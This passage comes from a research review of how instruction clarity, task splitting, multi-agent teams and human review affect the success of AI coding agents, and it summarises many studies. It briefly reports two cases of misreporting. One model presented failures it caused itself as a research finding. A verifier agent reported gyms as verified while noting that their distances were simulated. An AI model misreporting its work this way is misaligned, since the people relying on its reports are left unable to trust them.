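Wording did seem to matter more for tasks of medium difficulty. Among 575 tasks with close to average predicted success, a feature of the description was one of the five strongest influences on the prediction in 70% of cases, compared with 27% for the easiest tasks and 7% for the hardest. Wording may change the outcome mainly when an agent could easily either succeed or fail. However, the result partly comes from grouping tasks by predicted success, because a prediction stays near the average only when the size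 and repository measurements don't move it far in either direction.

### Small fixes that no agent found

Some short tasks are still too hard for every agent tested. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from Python projects. All 19 agents failed to solve the same 55 bugs. Twelve of these needed changes to at most ten lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour to fix.

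The fixes for these 12 bugs averaged 4.75 changed lines, against 3.76 for 25 similarly small bugs that every agent solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Their descriptions weren't obviously worse either. Two-thirds included code that reproduced the bug, compared with about a quarter for the other 25. Of the 90 features tested, five differed significantly between the groups at the 5% level, but chance alone should produce four or five.

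The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten, but they usually changed the wrong part of the program's design. In one bug, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for high-density screens, then saves the doubled value with the figure, so the resolution doubles again each time someone reloads it. The agent tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that handle the display. The accepted fix was three lines that restore the original value before saving.

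Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the 12 failures to poor judgment about a program's architecture. Those failures reflect the difficulty of the task, and a better-worded bug report might not help. But difficulty isn't always easy to separate from unclear instructions. In another of the ten, they contrast the fix suggested in the bug report with the redesign that the project accepted, so an agent could fail by following the report's suggestion.

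### Which missing facts hurt most

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite 500 bug reports so that each version lacked one or more kinds of information. On a sample of 700 rewrites, an agent's success rate fell to 23.7%, from 43.8% with the complete reports.

Evidence of the error itself, such as an error message or a description of the wrong output, accounted for an estimated 34% of the total influence that the different kinds of information had on success. Details of how to implement the fix accounted for 18%, and descriptions of the behaviour the user expected for about 11%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only suggestive.

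A bug report implies much of its goal, which is to make the program stop failing. That may be why the wanted behaviour matters so little here, even though a missing goal was so damaging in AM-Bench. An error message can also name the file and line where the failure occurred, which saves the agent a lot of searching. A new feature like PicoShare's passphrases has no error message, so the owner probably shouldn't apply this ranking to it.

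### Why more questions stop helping

If a fact is missing, the agent could ask for it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this on 250 incomplete bug reports. One model asked questions, GPT-5 answered them using the complete report, and a separate agent then attempted the fix. The researchers trained a small model, Clariti, to ask useful questions.

| Who asked | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
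|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

Clariti's questions recovered three-quarters of the success lost to the missing information. It did about as well as GPT-5, leading by three bugs, while asking 41% fewer questions. It asked for evidence of the error in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

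As models asked more questions, success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of the questions. Most users can share a stack trace (the record of where a program crashed) if asked. But a question like "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internals, which the agent could investigate better itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think such questions are harmful because they fill the agent's context with unusable material. When they trained Clariti without rewarding answerable questions, success was only 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing.

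That explanation is incomplete, because GPT-5 nano's questions raised success to 29.6% even though only about 34% of them were answerable, roughly the same share as for the badly trained Clariti. The user was also simulated and had exactly the information in the original report. A human user such as PicoShare's owner could open the code to answer a question, or might not know the answer to an easy one.

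*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports a much larger effect. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 89% of short programming problems when the instructions were clear and 9% after the researchers made them ambiguous. This doesn't show how much vague instructions normally reduce performance, because reviewers checked that each altered problem was impossible to solve without making assumptions, and GPT-4o had to write code without asking questions. The 9% is therefore roughly how often it guessed the missing details correctly.

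ClarEval compared how newer models ask for missing requirements in simulated conversations. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the requirements and needed 1.5 turns on average for each, because it tended to put its questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed 2.4 turns, often asking about a second gap only after the user had filled the first. For someone who leaves an agent running overnight, as Lynch did, a second round of questions could delay the work by another night.

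### Whether extra instructions help

The opposite mistake is to write too much. Many software projects keep a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions that coding agents load in every session. These files typically cover coding style, project structure and how to run tests.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested context files from three Python projects with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents worked on up to 17 real changes, each with no context file, the whole file, or a hint to look things up in a folder of notes. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs without the file and 56% with it, while Codex succeeded in 59% without it and 57% with it. Neither the file nor the notes made a clear difference.

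The experiment is too small to rule out a worthwhile effect. Even if the file changed the success rate by 30 percentage points, a test of this size would detect it only 57% of the time. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The failures give a better reason to think that the files weren't what the agents needed. In four near misses, the agent had built most of the change and then made a programming error or chosen the wrong approach. One, for instance, had written an entire optimisation step with a bug in it. A general guide to the project would not have fixed these mistakes.

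A context file can still change how an agent works. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent would otherwise have to learn by running it. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run on average instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. These results cover only a handful of tasks.

Extra instructions can also cost money, though the evidence is mixed. Khatri cites a larger study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which context files had no significant effect on success but raised the agent's running costs by more than 20%. Another study, by Lulla and colleagues, found that the files made agents work faster and produce less text.

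Longer instructions may have helped older models more than newer ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared SWE-agent, which gives the model about 350 characters of general instructions, with OpenHands, which gives it about 5,600. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 34% of the bugs when run in SWE-agent and 53% when run in OpenHands. The newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved 67% and 70%. SWE-agent and OpenHands also give the model different tools, so the original gap can't be due to the instructions alone.

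These results are compatible with AM-Bench's. Huang and colleagues removed facts that an agent couldn't reliably work out, such as which of several data sources was the official one, whereas much of a typical context file describes what an agent can learn by reading the code. PicoShare's owner would therefore do better to write a sentence about what should happen to old links than a page about how the code is organised.

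### Tidy benchmarks and ordinary work

A benchmark task usually needs clear instructions so that a program can grade the result. METR (2026) acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in this way, and also in how much background they require and how "messy" they are. Another problem is that AI companies train models heavily on tasks that programs can grade. METR argues that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark's tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones companies train on, which is hard to achieve.

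*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models in October on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision.

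The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. But unclear instructions don't explain every failure. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A careful researcher would have spotted the mistake without being told to look for it.

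Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two in its title, met Epoch's employee standard. These tests lean towards what AI can't yet do, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. By October it had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

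Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based 80% time horizons and in-house work for OpenAI, and a 41-fold gap for Google. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Critics have objected that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead and Naam barely uses its data, and that some workplace tasks may be impossible. The last objection is the most relevant to clarity, because a task can be impossible as delegated if nobody has told the agent something it needs to know. Impossible tasks also have a surprisingly large effect on 80% horizons.

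If 15% of the tasks people delegate are impossible as given, whatever their length, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours on possible tasks and follows METR's curve with β at 0.6. If every task is possible, its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. If 15% are impossible, its 80% horizon drops to about 10 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only to about 2.6 hours.

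The ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is then about 0.06, near the low end of what OpenAI's figures implied. A modest share of badly specified tasks could therefore make an agent look very weak at the 80% level even if it handles long tasks fairly well. But the 15% share is invented, and it shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of five, well short of Naam's 33.

### Separating clarity from difficulty

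None of these studies varies both instruction clarity and task length. AM-Bench comes closest, but it stopped every run after five minutes, so it can't show whether vague instructions do more damage on long tasks.

How large a task should be depends partly on whether vague instructions omit one shared fact or a separate detail for each piece. Suppose an agent succeeds at one piece of the PicoShare feature 90% of the time with clear instructions and 60% with vague ones, and the feature has four such pieces. With clear instructions and independent errors, it would complete the feature 66% of the time. If the vague instructions omit one fact that affects all four pieces, success should fall by a third, as it does for a single piece, to 44%. If each piece has its own unstated decision, success should fall to 13%. One extra sentence would supply a single missing fact, but a separate gap in every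 piece would be a better reason to delegate the pieces one at a time and answer questions in between.

Researchers could also give the same unclear request to people. For the Matplotlib bug, they could give the same report and code to good programmers who have never seen the project. If most of them also started rewriting the display files, the bug report was probably missing something. If most found the three-line fix, the agents had the information they needed and failed because the problem was too hard for them.

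## Whether splitting a task raises the chance of success

A split task succeeds only if every piece does. Splitting therefore raises the chance of success only if the agent does much better on the pieces than on the whole, or if someone checks each piece and has the agent redo the ones that fail.

### One eight-hour task or eight one-hour tasks

A curve that fits METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour, is

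*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/14.5)^0.53),

where *t* is the task's length in hours of human work and *p* is the chance of success. METR's later correction makes little difference here.

On this curve, the agent completes an eight-hour task 58% of the time and a one-hour task 80.5% of the time. If someone splits the eight-hour task into eight one-hour tasks and nobody checks the work, the agent gets all eight right only 18% of the time. The table also shows the results when a perfect check catches every error and retries succeed as often as first tries.

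| How the agent gets the work | Chance of success | Work redone on average |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, no check | 58% | None |
| Whole, check and one retry | 82% | 3.4 hours |
| Whole, check and up to two retries | 92% | 4.8 hours |
| Eight pieces, no checks | 18% | None |
| Eight pieces, check and one retry each | 73% | 1.6 hours |
| Eight pieces, check and up to two retries each | 94% | 1.9 hours |

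A job split into checked pieces succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 58% for an unchecked whole job. The fairer comparison is with a whole job that also gets a check and a retry, which succeeds 82% of the time. Splitting reduces repeated work, because a failed piece takes one hour to redo and a failed whole job takes eight. With two retries, the split job succeeds slightly more often than the whole job and requires less than half as much repeated work.

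The 18% estimate for the unchecked pieces is probably too low. If the hours of an eight-hour job were equally hard and independent, an agent that completes the job 58% of the time would have to get each hour right about 93% of the time. An hour of a longer job evidently differs from a separate one-hour task. By the fifth hour, the agent already knows the code and can fix mistakes it made in the second. The result also depends on how steeply the success curve falls as tasks get longer. With METR's average slope and the same 50% horizon, the whole job would succeed 63% of the time and the unchecked pieces 47%. With a constant failure rate, both would succeed 68% of the time.

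The 73% is probably too optimistic, because agents tend to get the same result each time they try a task. Suppose half of the failures on one-hour pieces happen because the agent can't do the piece at all. With one retry per piece, the agent would then get all eight right only 40% of the time, and unlimited retries would raise that only to 44%. Both figures are below the 58% for the whole job, which suggests that most jobs contain no impossible pieces and a few contain several.

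The chance of success depends as much on the check as on the retry. If the check catches 70% of errors, as in the earlier cost example for two-hour pieces, all eight pieces succeed 49% of the time with one retry each. These estimates also assume that eight correct pieces make a correct whole.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task so finely that each agent handled a single step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. Models that attempt the whole puzzle in one go usually manage five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

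In the MAKER system, an agent receives the previous move, the current position of the disks and a rule for choosing the next move. It returns that move and the new position, which go to the next agent. Several agents answer each step independently, and MAKER accepts the first answer to lead every other by *k* votes.

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The vote is then a race between two candidates, and the correct one wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). A task of *s* steps succeeds if the correct answer wins every race, which has probability

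*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of a wrong winner by (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the agent's accuracy on a single step. At 99% accuracy, that factor is 1/99. Without voting, an agent with 99% accuracy has practically no chance of getting a million steps right. Its chance rises to 34% with a required lead of three votes and to 99% with a lead of four.

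In the same analysis, larger pieces cost more. If each agent makes *m* moves, two correct agents have to agree on all of them, and the expected cost grows roughly in proportion to *k*/*p*^(*m* − 1). For a 95% chance of overall success at 99% accuracy per move, giving each agent ten moves costs only about 9% more than giving it one. A hundred moves per agent cost about twice as much as one, and a thousand cost about 17,000 times as much.

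Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. They accepted a move once it led by three votes, and every accepted move was correct. The result depended on different agents making different mistakes. When the researchers ran 10,000 sample moves twice, no move was wrong both times. MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and more likely to share an error. One move still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper reproduces for that move, the agents mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. If most agents had made that mistake, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

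The experiment shows that an unreliable model can carry out a known procedure almost perfectly. It doesn't show that agents can find the procedure, because every prompt included it. If the last move wasn't the smallest disk, the agent was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The researchers supplied the procedure to separate carrying out a plan from devising one, and they acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle. In a preliminary test, their agents also voted on how to divide up multiplication problems. With enough votes, the agents solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

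Voting is harder to use for software. Ten agents asked to write PicoShare's passphrase check would write ten different programs, several of them correct. Before the votes could be counted, something would have to judge which programs are equivalent, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model for this. Voting also wouldn't reveal anything missing from the list of subtasks, such as the old download address.

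### Varying the size of the steps

Splitting a task usually changes what is in the agent's context as well as how much it has to do. *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating these effects. GPT-4 Turbo set itself a subgoal, worked on it, and then replaced the detailed record with a summary. Across five simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and changing a tyre, the average success rate rose from 21% to 42%, and the agent's context was 35% shorter.

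In a further test, the researchers kept the subgoals but left the full record in view. Subgoals alone raised success by 30 percentage points, but made the context 13% longer and the runs 6% slower. Hiding the finished work raised success by another 20 points. When the researchers replaced the summary with the last thing the agent had observed, success fell by 30 points, so the agent still has to carry forward the right facts when old material is cleared away.

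In *Beyond Entangled Planning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated subtasks more strictly. In their system, task-decoupled planning, a supervisor draws up a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. The agent working on a subtask sees only its own history and the results it needs from earlier subtasks. If the agent planning transport can't find a return flight, for example, it changes the transport plan and leaves the hotel search alone.

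The tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o on 100 questions that required searching Wikipedia, 100 simulated science tasks and 120 travel-planning requests. The system's main advantage was that it used 70% to 82% fewer output tokens than one that revises its whole plan when something goes wrong. It was hardly more successful than a plain agent that picks one action at a time based on its full history. On the Wikipedia questions, it scored 73% to the plain agent's 72% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 69% to the plain agent's 73% with GPT-4o.

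The travel results show that a system can get parts of a plan right without getting the whole plan right. With DeepSeek, the divided system met 32.5% of the hard requirements, such as staying within the budget, against 15% for the plain agent. But only one of its 120 plans met every requirement, and with GPT-4o none did. The budget covers flights, hotels and meals together, so an agent that sees only the hotels can't tell whether the whole trip is within budget. The other methods did almost as badly, so division can't be the only cause.

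Other researchers have varied how detailed the plan is. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained a planner called AdaPlan-H to write plans with one to three levels of detail, depending on the task. They had five small models follow its plans on simulated household and science tasks. On household tasks left out of training, GPT-4o mini succeeded 83% of the time with these plans and 40% without any plan.

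Most of that gain came from having a good plan, since another trained planner that always wrote at a single level of detail reached 78%. Across the five models, adapting the level of detail added 3 to 7 percentage points on new household tasks and at most about 3 on new science tasks. Plans from an untrained planner lowered success in eight of ten household comparisons. With one model, they cut success on new tasks from 75% to 54%. Training a planner to write good plans also took a lot of work, because the training data required 15 versions of the plan for every task and repeated attempts at each version.

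*Adaptive Skill Granularity for Coding Agents*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), varies the size of a coding agent's individual actions. A small action might edit one file, while a large one moves a whole module (a file of related code) and updates every reference to it. An agent limited to small actions solved all 12 coding tasks, using about 7,200 tokens on average. Limited to large actions, it solved seven and used half as many tokens. When a program chose the action size for each task based on the results of earlier runs, the agent solved all 12 with about 5,500 tokens.

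The researchers also deliberately made the large actions fail in seven tasks. When the failure came before any useful work, all seven tasks succeeded after a switch to small actions, and none succeeded without it. When the failure came after the work was finished, switching only wasted tokens. This is a pilot study with very few tasks, but the pattern seems plausible. Starting large and dividing after a failure uses fewer resources than dividing everything in advance, as long as something detects the failure.

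Shorter tasks also help when developers train agents. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, used tasks that followed the same decision rules but needed different numbers of actions. Longer tasks made training unstable even though each decision was no harder. Bundling several actions into one, or adding subgoals, made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle and web navigation. Agents trained on the shorter versions often completed longer ones too.

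That last finding may not hold widely. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned to do four-step tasks perfectly but completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, its accuracy after the fourth step was 69% on the eight-step tasks and 50% on the 16-step ones, so accumulated mistakes weren't the only problem. The longer tasks also gave the model more material to keep track of, so length wasn't the only difference.

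### What several agents cost

The pieces of a split task can all go to one agent in turn, or to several agents that have to tell each other what they have done. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. In the fourth, they had a lead agent and could also talk to each other. The researchers used nine models and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

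| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third examines operations, and a lead agent then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. Teams gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents took up tokens that a single agent would have used for the task.

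In the bug-fixing test, which is the closest to PicoShare, no kind of team beat a single agent on average. But each combination of model and team attempted only 20 bugs, so the results are typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and the teams' small losses could easily be chance. The teams also had the same budget as the single agent, and might do better with a larger one.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The bug-fixing and crafting results fit this, but the best team did slightly better on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The effect behind this threshold was only suggestive after a correction for testing many effects at once, and the researchers call it a directional pattern because six benchmarks are few to generalise from. If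 the threshold holds, teams should be worthwhile for fewer jobs as models get stronger.

Because they had to coordinate, teams needed between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, from about seven for one agent to 69 for six and 157 for ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents on application-building tasks. Total token use kept rising as agents were added, so eight isn't necessarily the best number.

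Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the agents' token use, rather than the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Having a lead agent check the work does seem to help.

### How errors pass from one agent to the next

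Kim and colleagues sort team errors using earlier work by Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 ways multi-agent systems fail and grouped them broadly into bad specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and poor verification. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) drew partly on the same collection of failures and traced each of 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure.

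In runs that could be compared by length, this error typically came 18% of the way through. The most common kind was a bad decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by made-up facts or results (26%). Coordination errors started only 8% of the failures, but they could be very damaging. In one system, a manager agent assembles a group of specialists. In a fifth of that system's failed runs, the error came before the specialists began, usually because the manager had garbled the task or replaced it, which left the specialists working on the wrong one.

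In 72% of the failed runs, later agents could have noticed the error because something in the record contradicted it before the run ended. In most of those runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in some an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

This matters for the earlier calculation, which assumed that a retry has a fresh chance of success. In 34 of the runs, agents responded to the error, for example by retrying or replanning, but they never fully removed it. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix it in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. For example, redoing one PicoShare subtask won't help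 if the list of subtasks is wrong.

An AI model, Claude, did the study's tracing, and no human has yet checked a sample of it. In runs that had existing human labels, Claude's starting points were within one step of those labels 59% of the time. Most of the sample came from two systems. It contains only failures, so it can't show whether a single agent would have done better. The early errors need not conflict with the finding by Srinivasan and colleagues that a run's first steps barely predict its outcome, because an early mistake is much easier to recognise after reading the whole run and knowing that it failed.

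### When division should help

For the eight-hour job, splitting pays off if

*r*⁸ · *j* > *W*,

where *r* is the chance that a piece ends up correct after any checks and retries, *j* is the chance that eight correct pieces work together, and *W* is the chance of success for the whole job with similar checks. With a perfect check and one independent retry, *W* was 82%. If correct pieces fit together 95% of the time, *r* has to be above 98%. If they fit together only 80% of the time, splitting can't win however well someone checks the pieces. It might still be worth doing to save repeated work.

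Financial analysis probably has a high *j*, because each agent's findings mean much the same whatever the others find. Travel planning has a low *j* because its parts share a budget. PicoShare is in between. The upload form and the database change could be separate tasks, but every route to a file has to enforce the same rule, so it makes sense to give one agent all the routes as a single task. Raising *r* requires a test that catches errors in each piece and a second try that differs from the first, perhaps with a different model or new information about what went wrong.

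A useful experiment would give the same agent many features like PicoShare's, each in several forms with the same token budget. One form would present the whole feature as a single task. A second would do the same but list ten subtasks in the instructions. Because the list contains information, such as the existence of the old download address, this form would show how much that information helps without dividing the task. A third would assign the same ten subtasks in separate sessions, to show what the agent gains from a clear context window and what it loses by forgetting its earlier work.

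The last two forms would add tests and retries, one after each subtask and the other only at the end of the feature. In every form, the researchers would use a hidden set of tests to judge the finished feature. Telling a 58% success rate from a 73% one would take roughly 150 different features in each form. To measure *j* directly, the researchers should also count how often all ten subtasks pass their own tests but the finished feature fails the hidden ones.

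## Whether people catch more errors in smaller deliveries

In the cost example for the eight-hour job, the rates at which people catch errors, 90% in half-hour pieces and 40% in the whole job, were assumptions without evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people catch silent defects in pieces about as small as a delivery gets.

### One function at a time

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks. For each, they read a list of requirements, had a coding agent write a single function, and submitted it once it passed some automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

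Each participant had two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the checks for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The order varied between participants. After the first round, all participants saw how their three solutions had done.

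Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Success rates on tasks of similar size ranged from 8% to 75%. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

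If reviewers in the eight-hour example caught 39% of errors at every size and a missed error lost 20 hours, the job would take about 6.6 hours as one piece, 8.5 as four and 10.7 as sixteen. These figures make small pieces look worse than they are, because the 39% excludes errors that the automatic checks reveal. Although the participants were mostly intermediate programmers doing laboratory tasks, and at least one admitted to making less effort because the stakes felt low, 39% is still far below 90%.

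### Why the reviews failed

One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did before handing over a function with a silent defect. The 43 misses break down as follows.

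| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one that existed | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it properly | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. They had little code to read, so their main difficulty was thinking of the right test. PicoShare's owner would face the same difficulty. A general check, such as trying a few wrong passphrases, would pass, so the owner would have to think of a more specific one, such as requesting a protected file from its old address. A smaller delivery might help if it draws attention to a single requirement, but it could also hide a problem that involves two pieces.

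People who fixed a defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it averaged 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The people who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which suggests they were reading or thinking. A reviewer's activity in the editor may therefore be a poor measure of how carefully they are working.

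Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, since over 90% did so in both rounds, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. Seeing their first results may have taught them what the automatic checks could miss, though some of the gain could have come from practice.

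### After a run of correct work

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from six people, and one more fix would have doubled the rate from 9% to 18%.

Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the defect came before or after the visible failure in its round. The 50% is only slightly above that rate, while the 9% is far below it. If the pattern is real, most of it may come from people relaxing after a success rather than becoming more careful for a while after a visible failure.

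This would especially be a problem for small deliveries. In the eight-hour example, each half-hour piece had a 4% chance of failing, so a reviewer would see about 23 correct pieces for every faulty one. The whole job failed half the time, so its reviewer would have much more reason to stay suspicious. In the experiment, two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty. If one correct task is enough to make people less vigilant, 23 in a row could make them much less so, and detection in everyday work could be worse than 39%. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment saw a run that long.

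### Whether pull requests have grown

Reviewers at work also have a queue of other changes waiting, so laboratory tasks can't show what limits them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

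Firms adopted coding agents at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes in work at firms that had adopted agents with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. This comparison isolates the effect of agents only if work would otherwise have changed in similar ways at both groups of firms.

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. The number of tasks and projects that firms marked as resolved didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task and found no sign that tasks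 had become bigger.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together increased saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%.

The review figures come from secondhand accounts. Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) covers the same 718 firms. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes an update from November, which covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026.

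| Change after adopting agents | 718 firms | 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Resolved tasks | Not significant | +14%, borderline |

According to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, while the size of pull requests didn't change significantly. If that's right, longer reviews can't be the result of bigger pull requests.

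If lines of code rise by 30% and pull requests by 23%, the average pull request gets about 6% longer. The November figures also give about 6%. This estimate is rough because it divides one average effect by another, but a 6% increase in length can't plausibly explain a 50% increase in review time.

Two other sources suggest that pull requests have grown. Jellyfish reports that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average. This could be consistent with the 6% figure, because a firm's average would rise by 6% if a third of its pull requests were AI-assisted and the rest stayed the same size. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 67% of whom said that pull requests had grown. The survey collected impressions rather than measurements of the code, and its sponsor sells AI code review.

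If size isn't the cause, the main candidates are the number of changes and their quality. In the November figures, pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer to start, which is what a longer queue would produce. But reviews also took 59% longer once they had begun. That could mean the code needs more repair, which would fit the extra comments and requests for changes. It could also mean that reviewers are switching between more changes at once, or that firms have become stricter. An engineer interviewed for the study said their company began requiring a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code after AI-generated changes had caused outages.

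Splitting the same work into more pull requests wouldn't obviously help with any of these, unless agents write better code for smaller tasks. Woodruff also points out that 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. A firm can't easily hire more of these people, and each extra pull request needs one of them to review it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers did at one software company, using data on 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

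| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

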